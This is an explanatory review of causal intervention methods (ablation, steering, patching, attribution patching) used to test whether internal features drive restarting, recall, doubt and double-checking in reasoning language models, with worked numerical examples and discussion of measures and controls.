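# Do internal features drive restarting, recall and double-checking? Causal intervention experiments on reasoning models

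## Reasoning traces, internal features and the question of what drives what

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, often at great length before it gives an answer. Most traces include steps where the model starts again, recalls facts, expresses doubt or checks results it already has. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, look for signals inside the model that accompany these behaviours. They then alter the signals while the model runs to see whether the behaviour changes, which is called a causal intervention.

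Reasoning traces are long. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model ten hard mathematics problems, and its traces averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens (words and pieces of words). A second language model sorted the sentences by function. Calculation made up 32.7%, recalled facts 20.1%, and expressions of uncertainty, including changes of course, 14.0%. Some of these steps help a model catch its own mistakes, but many look redundant. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted the answers that three 32-billion-parameter models proposed on five benchmarks. Between 84% and 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed that answer five to nine times on average before stopping.

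### Four behaviours in one problem

A small arithmetic puzzle illustrates these behaviours. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model for three prime numbers that add up to 100. The model restated the task, recalled what a prime number is and listed the first few. After finding an answer, it went back to check whether a solution without 2 might exist. None does, because three odd numbers have an odd sum and 100 is even. One of the primes has to be 2, and the other two have to add up to 98, as 19 and 79 do.

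That trace contains recall and double-checking but no restart, and hardly any doubt beyond a "Hmm, okay". For this problem, restarting and heavy doubt appear only in continuations that Troitskii and colleagues produced by strengthening a feature inside the model, so the table separates these continuations from the trace.

| Behaviour | Meaning | Words from the primes problem | Feature strengthened? |
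|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting | Going back to the beginning | "Maybe I should start over" | Yes |
| Recalling a fact | Stating knowledge the question does not supply | "no divisors other than 1 and themselves" | No |
| Expressing doubt | Stating uncertainty about the work | "I don't know", many times over | Yes |
| Double-checking | Testing an answer already reached | "just to make sure there are no other combinations" | No |

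Models also express doubt and change course when nobody intervenes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace about a riddle that asks what has cities without houses, forests without trees and rivers without water. The answer is a map. In one sentence the model writes "That might be a stretch, though", and in another it drops the idea of a city without residential buildings with "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that" displays cities. The second sentence is an example of backtracking, which means leaving the current line of reasoning to revise it or try another. Restarting is backtracking to the beginning.

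Studies label these behaviors somewhat differently. For Venhoff and colleagues, backtracking means abandoning the current approach for a different strategy. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) ties it to detecting an error, while Bogdan and colleagues place it under uncertainty and give self-checking its own category. The same sentence can therefore count as backtracking in one paper and as doubt in another, which makes their percentages hard to compare.

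Comparisons are safer within a single labelling scheme. Venhoff and colleagues ran five reasoning models and five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote about twice as much (27.6 sentences against 14.4). They used a larger share of those sentences to backtrack, express doubt and test examples, and a smaller share to recall facts. Since ordinary models also recall facts, backtracking and open doubt are much more characteristic of reasoning models than recall is.

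### Tokens, layers, directions and features

A language model takes in text as tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the model that Bogdan and colleagues used. At each layer the model holds a vector for each token, a list of typically several thousand numbers. This vector is the activation. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

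h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The vector that leaves the last layer fixes the probabilities of the next token. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Because everything in the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can add a vector too, and the later layers process it along with the rest.

A direction is a vector in this space that researchers can add to an activation, remove from it or measure in it. They measure how much of the direction an activation contains by projecting the activation onto it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent many concepts as directions, so adding a concept's direction pushes the output toward that concept. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

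A feature is a direction in a model's activations, with a strength at each token, that researchers think represents a concept. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition that also requires the feature to be causally relevant to that concept. The looser definition suits the experiments on reasoning traces better, because causal relevance is what the experiments are meant to test.

One way to find a direction for a behaviour is to start with labelled passages. For backtracking, researchers average the activations over passages in which the model backtracks and subtract the average over a comparison set. The result, called a difference of means, is the direction. This method finds directions only for behaviours that somebody thought to label.

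A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's vector by its strength and adds the results to approximate the original activation. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, which favours descriptions with few active features. SAE features are often easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated concepts. A person or another language model must still name each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

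A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once so that their features can be compared. Troitskii and colleagues trained theirs on a reasoning model and the base model it was made from, using residual stream activations after layer 15. Each of its 32,768 features has one strength per token, shared by both models, and a separate vector for each model. If a feature's vector is long in the reasoning model and close to zero in the base model, reasoning training may have introduced the feature. This way of sorting features is imperfect, and Troitskii and colleagues tell readers to treat it with caution.

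### Why a feature that accompanies checking may not cause it

A feature that is strong whenever a model double-checks may cause the checking, or it may equally be an effect of it. A language model takes its own output as input, so once the words "let me verify" appear in the trace, the activations at every later token can carry the information that a check is under way. A feature that only encoded this information would be strong throughout the check without having helped start it.

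Checks tend to open with "Wait" or "But", so a feature that detects the word "wait" will look like a checking feature when researchers compare passages with and without checks. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, inserted a few such telltale tokens into text that contained no reasoning. These tokens alone activated 45% to 90% of the features that a standard comparison had flagged as possibly related to reasoning, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

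Looking only at the token just before the check rules out some of these possibilities, because the model has not yet written the word that signals the check, but a shared cause remains possible. Cheng and colleagues derived a direction from the confidence that models reported in their answers. Subtracting it at the end of a proposed answer raised the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "Hmm" by 0.36 to 0.42 in the three models. If low confidence makes a model check, it could also activate another feature that has no influence on checking, and that feature would still correlate with checking.

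Reading a sentence's function from a model's activations more accurately does not show whether those activations drive its behaviour. Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise a sentence's function from the last layer's activations, and it correctly identified 79% of the uncertainty sentences, so the activations do contain this information. But as *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes in discussing earlier work, activations can contain a readable signal that does not control the model's output.

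An intervention tests whether a feature drives a behavior by setting the feature's value instead of waiting for it to vary. In Judea Pearl's causal notation, do(f = 0) means that the experimenter sets feature f to zero. Let x be the text so far and B the event that the model now begins a check. The feature's effect at that point is the difference between P(B | x) and P(B | x, do(f = 0)). The runs with and without the intervention share the same text and differ at one point inside the model. Collecting passages in which f happens to be zero would not give the same quantity, because those passages may also come from easier problems.

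Ablation removes a feature or component, for example by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average value. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Patching replaces an activation with the one the model had on a different input. An intervention shows that a feature is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it prevents the behaviour. Neither implies the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may have several routes to one behaviour, each sufficient by itself.

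### Three questions that studies often merge

A description such as "the double-checking feature" seems to answer three questions: what activates the feature, what changes when someone alters it, and whether the model relies on it when nobody intervenes. Each answer needs its own evidence.

Researchers mostly learn what activates a feature by reading the text it responds to. Troitskii and colleagues ran 200,000 text samples through their crosscoder and kept the 100 that activated each feature most. The features that contributed most to the probability of "wait" were active largely on "wait" and "But". Ma and colleagues tested what activates features experimentally, by inserting tokens into the text. Because these insertions change only the text directly, they don't show how the feature affects the model's output.

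What a feature does can differ from what activates it because an SAE feature consists of two vectors, one that the encoder uses to read the residual stream and one that the decoder uses to write to it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) examined both vectors in non-reasoning models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder vectors of many early-layer features matched particular input tokens, but few of the decoder vectors pushed toward particular output tokens. By the last layer, more than half of the decoder vectors did. Liu and Deng then set selected features to zero, in this model and in Gemma-2-9B, and measured the score of the output token most closely tied to each. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, the score changed more than it did when they removed a comparison feature of matched size. So the features that activate on "wait" need not be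 the ones that make the model write it.

The hardest question is whether the model relies on a feature when it runs normally. Steering identifies what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle", a place where an intervention changes the output. At the highest strength Troitskii and colleagues used, the added vector was one and a half times as long as the activation it was added to. A restart under steering that strong shows that the direction can produce a restart, but the model may restart by other means without steering. Ablation comes closer to answering the question because it removes activity that was really present. However, it can make a feature the model normally uses appear unused, because another part of the model may compensate for the loss and preserve the behaviour.

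Papers often present evidence for one question as an answer to another. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence, often because of verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates". Venhoff and colleagues, for example, conclude from steering experiments that linear directions "mediate" reasoning behaviours. The experiments show that adding or subtracting these directions makes the behaviours more or less frequent. Establishing mediation requires further evidence that the model's computation runs through these directions without steering.

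### Which models researchers have studied

Much of this work uses DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. These are Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained to reason in the style of its larger model R1, which has 671 billion. Troitskii and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, and Bogdan and colleagues mainly used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version. Venhoff and colleagues counted behaviours in five R1-Distill models and steered three, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters.

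All of these models are open, meaning that anyone can download their weights. The experiments require this because do(f = 0) involves stopping the computation at a given layer, changing the vector and letting the later layers continue. A commercial chatbot usually returns only text. A crosscoder comparison also needs the base model's activations. Model size matters too. Troitskii and colleagues trained three crosscoders in 18 hours on at most eight graphics processors, which is within reach of a university group.

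Relying on one family of models makes it harder to know whether findings generalize. The distilled models learned to reason by imitating R1's traces, and in 2025 Venhoff and colleagues left open whether their findings would carry over to models that learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Cheng and colleagues have since tested Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 alongside an R1-Distill model, all at 32 billion parameters, and their confidence direction changed the probability of backtracking in all three. Most published experiments on reasoning traces use models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and their results may not extend to much larger models.

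## How features are ablated, steered and patched

An intervention on a feature replaces the activation h with an edited activation h′, and the operations differ in how they compute h′. As a toy example, take an activation with two numbers instead of several thousand, h = (3, 4). Its length ‖h‖ is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Let an SAE feature with direction v = (0, 1) have strength f = 2.5 at this token.

### Removing a feature or a whole direction

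SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation as

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where each f is a feature's strength, each v is its direction, b is a constant vector and ε is the error, meaning the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

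Zeroing a feature should take away that feature's contribution and nothing else, so the error has to stay in:

h′ = h − f v.

In the example this gives (3, 4) − 2.5 × (0, 1) = (3, 1.5). Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did this for whole sets of features. They encoded the activation, set the strengths of the chosen features to zero, decoded the rest and added the original error back. Suppose the SAE reconstructs (3, 4) as (2.8, 3.6), leaving an error of (0.2, 0.4). Decoding without the feature gives (2.8, 1.1), which lacks both the feature and the error, so any change in the model's behaviour could come from losing either one. Adding the error back gives (3, 1.5) again.

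To measure single features, Hoang and colleagues instead ran the model on two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without, and compared the outputs. The error is missing from both runs, so it cannot explain the difference between them. However, the baseline run no longer exactly matches the original model.

Zeroing leaves 1.5 units along v in the example. An SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and some of what lies along v comes from other features, the constant or the error. Projecting the direction out removes all of it:

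h′ = h − (h · v) v,

where v has length 1 and h · v is the amount of v in h. Here h · v = 4, and the result is (3, 0). Projection also works for a difference of means, which comes without an SAE and therefore without a separate strength f to subtract.

Setting a direction to zero can produce an unusual activation if activations normally contain some of that direction. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, studied directions that separate one output language from another and used a centred version, h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v) v, where μ is the average activation, to reset the direction to its average. If the average along v were 1, the example would become (3, 1) instead of (3, 0). Zero is easier to defend for SAE features because, unlike single neurons, they have a resting value of zero. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024)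 points out that a feature's strength differs from zero only when the feature moves part of the activation away from its mean.

### Adding a direction

When Troitskii and colleagues steer, they scale the added direction by the length of the activation:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ v/‖v‖,

where α is the steering strength. Dividing by ‖v‖ gives the direction a length of 1, so α alone sets the size of the edit relative to the activation. At α = 1.5 the edit has length 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, and the example becomes (3, 11.5).

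Another convention is to scale the edit by the feature's maximum strength over a large body of text, f_max, and add α f_max v. With a maximum of 6 and α = 1, the example becomes (3, 10). Since the feature already had a strength of 2.5, its total is now 8.5, which is above the recorded maximum. Clamping avoids this overshoot by setting the strength to a chosen value c, so that h′ = h + (c − f) v. Clamping at 6 gives (3, 7.5), and clamping at 0 is the same as zeroing.

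Papers that steer with averaged directions use other units. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) add a multiple of the raw difference of means between steps that reflect on earlier work and steps that do not, so the size of their edit depends on how far apart the two means are. Srivastav scales the edit by the average gap between two languages at the given layer. A strength of 1 may therefore be a small edit in one paper and a very large one in another. Srivastav makes edits comparable by reporting their size relative to the activation, ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖. The last column of the table gives this ratio for the example.

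| Edit | New activation | Length of edit | Relative to ‖h‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the feature | (3, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Project the direction out | (3, 0) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Steer at α = 1.5 | (3, 11.5) | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The steering edit is three times as long as the ablation and points the opposite way. The difference in length is probably larger with real SAEs, because an activation is a sum of many features and a single feature rarely supplies half the activation's length. The model may never produce an activation like (3, 11.5) without steering, so steering results are limited evidence about its normal computation.

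### Patching from another run

Marks and colleagues define the effect of patching as

m(x | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x),

where x is the original input, a is the part of the model under test, a_patch is the value that part had in a run on another input, and m is a measure of the output. Their illustration uses "The teacher" and "The teachers" as inputs and compares the log-probabilities of "are" and "is". A component that carries grammatical number from the second input into the first should shift the model toward "are".

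An experimenter can patch a whole activation or only one feature. If the activation at the matching token in the other run is (2, 1), with a feature strength of 0.5, patching the whole activation gives (2, 1) and carries over every difference between the two inputs. Patching only the feature changes its strength from 2.5 to 0.5 and gives (3, 2).

Patching has an advantage over steering because it inserts a value that the model actually computed. However, it needs a second input whose tokens line up with the first. That is easy to arrange for "teacher" and "teachers" but hard for two reasoning traces, which soon diverge. When Marks and colleagues have only one input, they set the feature to zero instead.

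### Estimating thousands of ablations at once

Measuring the exact effect of ablating a feature requires a separate run of the model. For a crosscoder with 32,768 features, that means 32,768 edited runs and one normal run per passage. Attribution patching, also called attribution, estimates all these effects from one normal run and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

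The gradient g tells how fast the output measure M changes as each number in the activation changes. Take M to be the probability that the next token is "wait", and let g = (0.01, 0.02). At that rate, raising the second number by 1 would raise the probability by 0.02. The estimated contribution of a feature is its strength times the slope along its direction:

M(h) − M(h − f v) ≈ f (v · g).

In the example this is 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05, so attribution predicts that zeroing the feature lowers the probability of "wait" by 0.05, say from 0.30 to 0.25. A negative score marks a feature that makes "wait" less likely. The same gradient is used for every feature, so each additional one requires only a short multiplication. Troitskii and colleagues used this shortcut to choose features for their experiments on "wait".

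Because the formula multiplies by f, a feature that is inactive at the token scores zero. Attribution can therefore find features that contribute to "wait" in the passages at hand, but it misses inactive features that would produce "wait" if switched on.

### Where the linear estimate misleads

The gradient is the slope at h, but the edit moves some distance away from h, and the slope may change along the way. For example, if the probability of "wait" started at 0.03, it could not fall by 0.05, but the formula could still predict that it would.

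Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as a second-order term plus a smaller remainder. For an edit δ = h′ − h, the second-order term is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Suppose the curvature along v in the example is 0.008. Zeroing the feature then adds ½ × 0.008 × 2.5² = 0.025 to the predicted change of −0.05, so the probability falls by half as much as attribution predicted. For the steering edit, the linear prediction is a rise of 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.15, and the second-order term is 0.225, which is larger than the prediction. The second-order term grows with the square of the edit, so a linear estimate that is tolerable for an ablation can be useless for strong steering.

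The curvature comes mainly from the layers after the edit. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the edited neuron alone, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. They then compared attribution with exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution underestimated it 4.4-fold and ranked it 27th, so a search that kept only the top 20 would have missed it.

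Some of these failures occur because an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A small change then barely moves the head's attention, so the gradient is close to zero even if a larger change would redirect it. *AtP* (2024) found many real effects that attribution missed for this reason. Attribution can also overestimate effects. It did so about twofold in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which scored connections between components and found only a weak correlation with exact patching (R² = 0.27). In the case the paper examined closely, the effect rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

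Attribution has been much more accurate for SAE features. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2, and the estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or higher. Marks and colleagues also found attribution accurate for SAE features in Pythia-70M, except near the start of the model, where it underestimated their effects. The estimates are plausibly accurate because removing a single feature is a small edit. These results are encouraging for experiments that score features by attribution, but both models are tiny by current standards and neither writes reasoning traces. Exact ablations in a reasoning model would be needed to show that the estimates hold there.

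To improve the estimate, Marks and colleagues compute the gradient at ten points between the original and the edited activation instead of only at the start. Zhang and Wang add the second-order term. They also divide its size by that of the linear estimate, and flag scores with a ratio above 0.3 as possibly unreliable. The example has a ratio of 0.025/0.05 = 0.5, so it would be flagged. In a 410-million-parameter model, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

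Averaging over many passages does not remove the errors, because they do not cancel. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and that a component misjudged on one prompt tends to be misjudged on others. They therefore measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted all the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On neurons in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact measurements of the highest-scoring components. The simplest safeguard is still to run exact ablations on the shortlisted features, which corrects their scores but cannot recover a feature that attribution left off the list.

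Even an exact ablation measures a feature's effect in only one context. Zeroing a feature always moves the activation along −v, but later layers process that change together with everything else in the text. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. Few features changed the scores in a consistent direction. In some passages, a feature may therefore have no effect on "wait", or an effect opposite to its average.

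### Layer, sign and strength

Whether an ablation works can depend on the layer. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model answering in Chinese, Srivastav projected out the language direction at each layer in turn. Removing it at early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters near 0.89, while removing it at the final layer lowered the share to 0.18. Testing only layer 10 would have suggested that the direction has little effect.

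Studies disagree about which layers tolerate strong steering. Srivastav steered output language in models from four families and found that strong edits to late layers, typically from about three quarters of the way through the model, always caused some form of breakdown, such as repetition. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) also steered output language, in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but found that strong edits severely damaged coherence at early layers, while late layers remained stable. Srivastav's models included a version of the same Llama, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the whole conflict. The two studies also scale their edits differently and test different ranges of strength, which may explain part of it. Whatever the cause, a layer that tolerates strong edits in one experiment may not tolerate them in another.

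For reasoning behaviours, the choice of layer also affects how an edit can be interpreted. Liu and Deng found that features push toward particular output tokens mostly in the last layers, so a late edit may only insert the word "wait", while an earlier one leaves the model more computation to change its approach. Yan and colleagues edit the attention and MLP outputs of every layer except the first six and the last six, a range that gave the highest accuracy in their tests.

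Reversing the sign of a steering edit does not simply reverse its effect. Steering the example at α = −0.5 subtracts 2.5 and gives (3, 1.5), the same result as zeroing. Steering at α = −1.5 gives (3, −3.5), as though the feature had a strength of −5. A standard SAE never assigns a negative strength, so this edit does much more than remove the feature. How well steering works can also depend on its direction. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, Srivastav counted how often steering produced the intended language without heavy repetition. Across all layers and strengths, steering from Chinese to English succeeded in 82.5% of outputs, and steering from English to Chinese succeeded in 6.6%.

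Stronger steering usually makes the target behaviour more frequent until the text becomes incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses this mathematically as a trade-off between the effect of steering and the distortion of the model's next-token predictions. Srivastav's test with 200 school science questions shows both effects. Without steering, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 92% correctly. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese on 98% of the questions, and it still got 80.5% right. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers, so measuring only the language would have made it look better than moderate steering.

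The best steering strength also depends on the layer, so tuning the two separately can mislead. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered a model to write more like a human user, testing 31 layers and three strengths. The strongest setting worked best at layers 11 to 13. From layer 16 on, it often did no better than the weakest, and at some later layers it did worse.

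### One token, each step or every token

The attribution example makes one edit, at the last token before a possible "wait". Steering experiments usually repeat the edit as the model writes, and the number of repetitions matters as much as the strength. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a separate maximum strength for each choice of position. For a Llama model, the maximum was 3 when steering every token, 5 for all the prompt tokens, and 80 for either the last prompt token alone or the output tokens alone. This suggests that repeated edits to the prompt caused much of the damage.

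Edits to the output can also accumulate over a long reasoning trace. Using grade-school mathematics problems, Yan and colleagues compared steering the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model at every generated token with steering it only at the first token of each step (a paragraph of the trace). A trace of 2,000 tokens may have only 10 to 20 steps, so the second method edits about 1% of the tokens or fewer. Steering at every token reduced accuracy markedly at strengths below −0.2 or above 0.3. Steering at the start of each step kept accuracy close to normal over the whole range they tested, which reached −0.96. They had also measured the direction at the start of each step, where the model is about to either reflect or carry on. In a test on harder mathematics problems, Troitskii and colleagues steered only the first 100 tokens because steering the full sequence degraded the text.

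An edit can affect later text in two ways. Later tokens can draw on the edited activation through attention, even if the words so far are the same. The edit can also change a written token, and every later token then depends on the changed text. Such a change soon becomes likely when edits are repeated. If each edit changes the next token in 5% of runs, 20 edits leave the text unchanged in about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰), and 2,000 edits leave it unchanged in practically none.

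The probability of the next token is the most direct measure of what an edit does, because the runs with and without the edit still share the same text. Later tokens reflect both the edit and the model's ordinary response to its own new words. If steering makes a model write "Wait" and a check follows, the word alone might have been enough to start the check. Inserting "Wait" at the same point in an unedited run would show whether it was.

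## What the experiments measure and which controls they need

To tell whether an edit changed a behaviour such as double-checking, an experimenter needs a numerical proxy for that behaviour. Studies of reasoning traces mostly use five measures, each of which can change while the behaviour stays the same: the probability of the next token, keyword counts, trace length, labels from another language model (an AI judge) and the accuracy of the final answers.

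### How each measure can mislead

The probability of "wait" covers only one of the many ways a model can begin a check. An edit that shifts probability from "Wait" to "Hmm" lowers this measure but may leave checks as frequent as before. An edit can also shift probabilities too little to change the model's answers. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 1,024 new questions, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers shifted by 0.37 in the intended direction, but the model did not choose the right answer measurably more often.

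Keyword counts depend heavily on a few words. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts phrases such as "hold on", "hmm" and "I made a mistake". The word "wait" alone made up 87% of the matches for reversals, so an edit that suppressed only this word would seem to remove most reversals. The paper therefore also computes every rate without "wait". Its list of phrases was fixed before the interventions began, so phrases could not be chosen because they responded to the interventions. Counts also don't show where the phrases occur. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that a single early backtrack often goes with a correct answer, while clusters of backtracking later in the trace go with wrong ones.

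A longer trace may contain more checks, or the model may be repeating itself. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as they answered open-ended questions. Some steered answers from one model had not ended after 4,096 tokens, and Raj excluded them. If average length had been the only measure, this breakdown would have counted as longer reasoning.

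An AI judge can apply a definition instead of a word list. The rubric in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts admissions of error, restarts, changes of strategy and discoveries of missed details. It excludes comparisons of two valid approaches and uses of "however" that don't admit an error. But a judge still relies on the wording, so it may accept "Wait, that's wrong" as backtracking even if the calculation continues unchanged.

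Judges also make mistakes. Luo and colleagues required their judge to reach an agreement score of 0.80 with three human raters. It reached 0.56, so they based their main conclusions on the human ratings. In a small trial reported in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Danish students rated some steered texts more favourably than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured any steering method. A judge validated on ordinary text may still be unreliable on steered text, which is often stranger.

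Accuracy shows whether an edit affected the result, but it can fall because the edit damaged the model's arithmetic. It can also stay level when the model stops checking, because most checks confirm an answer the model already had. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) instead measures how often steering changes the model's initial answer, called the flip rate. The flip rate includes gains and losses that cancel out in accuracy, but any edit that is disruptive enough will raise it.

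Another approach is to track which answer leads at each step. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in their activations without writing a trace. It counts a backtrack when one answer leads for at least three steps, then a different answer leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. Backtracks occurred on 32% of the problems, and accuracy was 34% higher on those problems than on the rest.

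### A "wait" before the answer settles and a "wait" after

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut each written trace off at many points, prompted the model for an answer and recorded the probability of the correct one. In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability tended to jump. They placed the jump at the point where the average probability over the next four steps most exceeded the average over the previous four.

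Before the jump, "wait" usually reopens or extends the problem, as in "Wait, but actually". Hwang and colleagues call this a "rethink" wait. After the jump, it usually introduces a check, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". They call this a "recall" wait, although it has little to do with recalling facts. The word therefore tends to mark backtracking early in a trace and double-checking late in it. An edit that replaced early waits with the same number of late ones would leave the total count unchanged.

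Counting keywords such as "wait" can mislead when comparing models, because the model that writes more of them may be less likely to move toward the correct answer after each one. Hwang and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which learned from about 1,000 reasoning traces. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many early "waits", but R1-Distill's were about four times as likely to be followed by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer.

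This method sorts each "wait" by its position, regardless of what the model does next. It also requires the probability of the correct answer to rise at some point in the trace, so it cannot sort the "waits" in a trace that never gets near the answer, where backtracking might have helped most.

### What each control rules out

Even a good measure doesn't show why the behaviour changed. Controls test other explanations for the change by keeping some properties of the experiment fixed and changing others.

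| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any edit of this size has the effect |
| Random features of equal activity | Removing any equally active features has the effect |
| Direction from shuffled labels | The choice of passages or the averaging method produces the effect |
| Random direction of equal disruption | Any edit that disturbs the output this much has the effect |
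| Unrelated tasks | The edit damages the model in general |
| Both signs and several strengths | The effect does not depend on which way or how far the edit goes |
| Held-out prompts | The effect is peculiar to the prompts used to choose the edit |

Raj ran most of these controls together. Raj steered models with difference-of-means directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and measured the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour in a two-way choice. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, steering moved this probability in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on held-out questions. For each combination, Raj also tried 20 random directions of equal length, 20 directions from shuffled labels, and random directions matched for disruption. All three kinds of control had average gains of about zero.

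Matching for disruption is stricter than matching for length, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. The usual measure of disruption is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / p′(w)],

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens w, p is the model's normal probability and p′ is the probability under steering. Luo and colleagues note that for a small edit of strength c along direction v, KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes the model's sensitivity. Two directions of equal length can therefore have very different divergences. To match them, an experimenter adjusts c for each direction until the average divergence on unrelated prompts is the same.

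Random directions can have an effect even if their average effect is zero. Raj's average covers steering both toward and away from each behaviour, so a random edit that always pushed answers the same way would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other. Luo and colleagues steered only against sycophancy, and their 320 random directions, matched for disruption, had on average 26.5% of the real direction's effect, though none reached all of it. If they had compared the real direction only with the unsteered model, they would have counted that 26.5% as specific to the real direction.

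Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, found a similar shift when they steered a 32-billion-parameter model to write stories with more or fewer events that change relations between characters. At the two highest steering strengths, a random direction of equal length lowered the share of such events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points compared with no steering. At the second-highest strength, the real direction raised the share by 17.1 points and its reverse lowered it by 24.4. Compared with the random direction, the changes were +23.7 and −17.8 points, so the comparison with no steering had understated the increase and overstated the decrease. Jung and colleagues used only one random direction, so their results don't show how much the effect varies between random directions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a new random direction for each example.

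Shuffling labels is a weaker control than it seems because it can produce a direction close to the real one. The experimenter swaps the two members of each contrasting pair with probability one half and averages the differences again. If most pairs differ along the same line, the new average still lies close to that line, and rescaling it restores its strength. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Luo and colleagues found a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction for 25.3% of their 320 shuffled directions. The four shuffled directions that had a larger effect than the real one all had cosines above 0.80.

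Collecting more pairs does not solve the problem. Luo and colleagues show that the typical size of the cosine is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the real direction with length 1, and rms stands for root mean square. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula. About as many shuffled directions point away from the real one as toward it, so their effects can average zero, as in Raj's study, even when single ones are strong. Reporting the spread of the effects and the cosines would reveal this.

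Outperforming random directions also does not show that a direction is the only one that works. In the same experiment, directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real direction still had 73% of its effect, so a direction that steers checking may be one of many that can.

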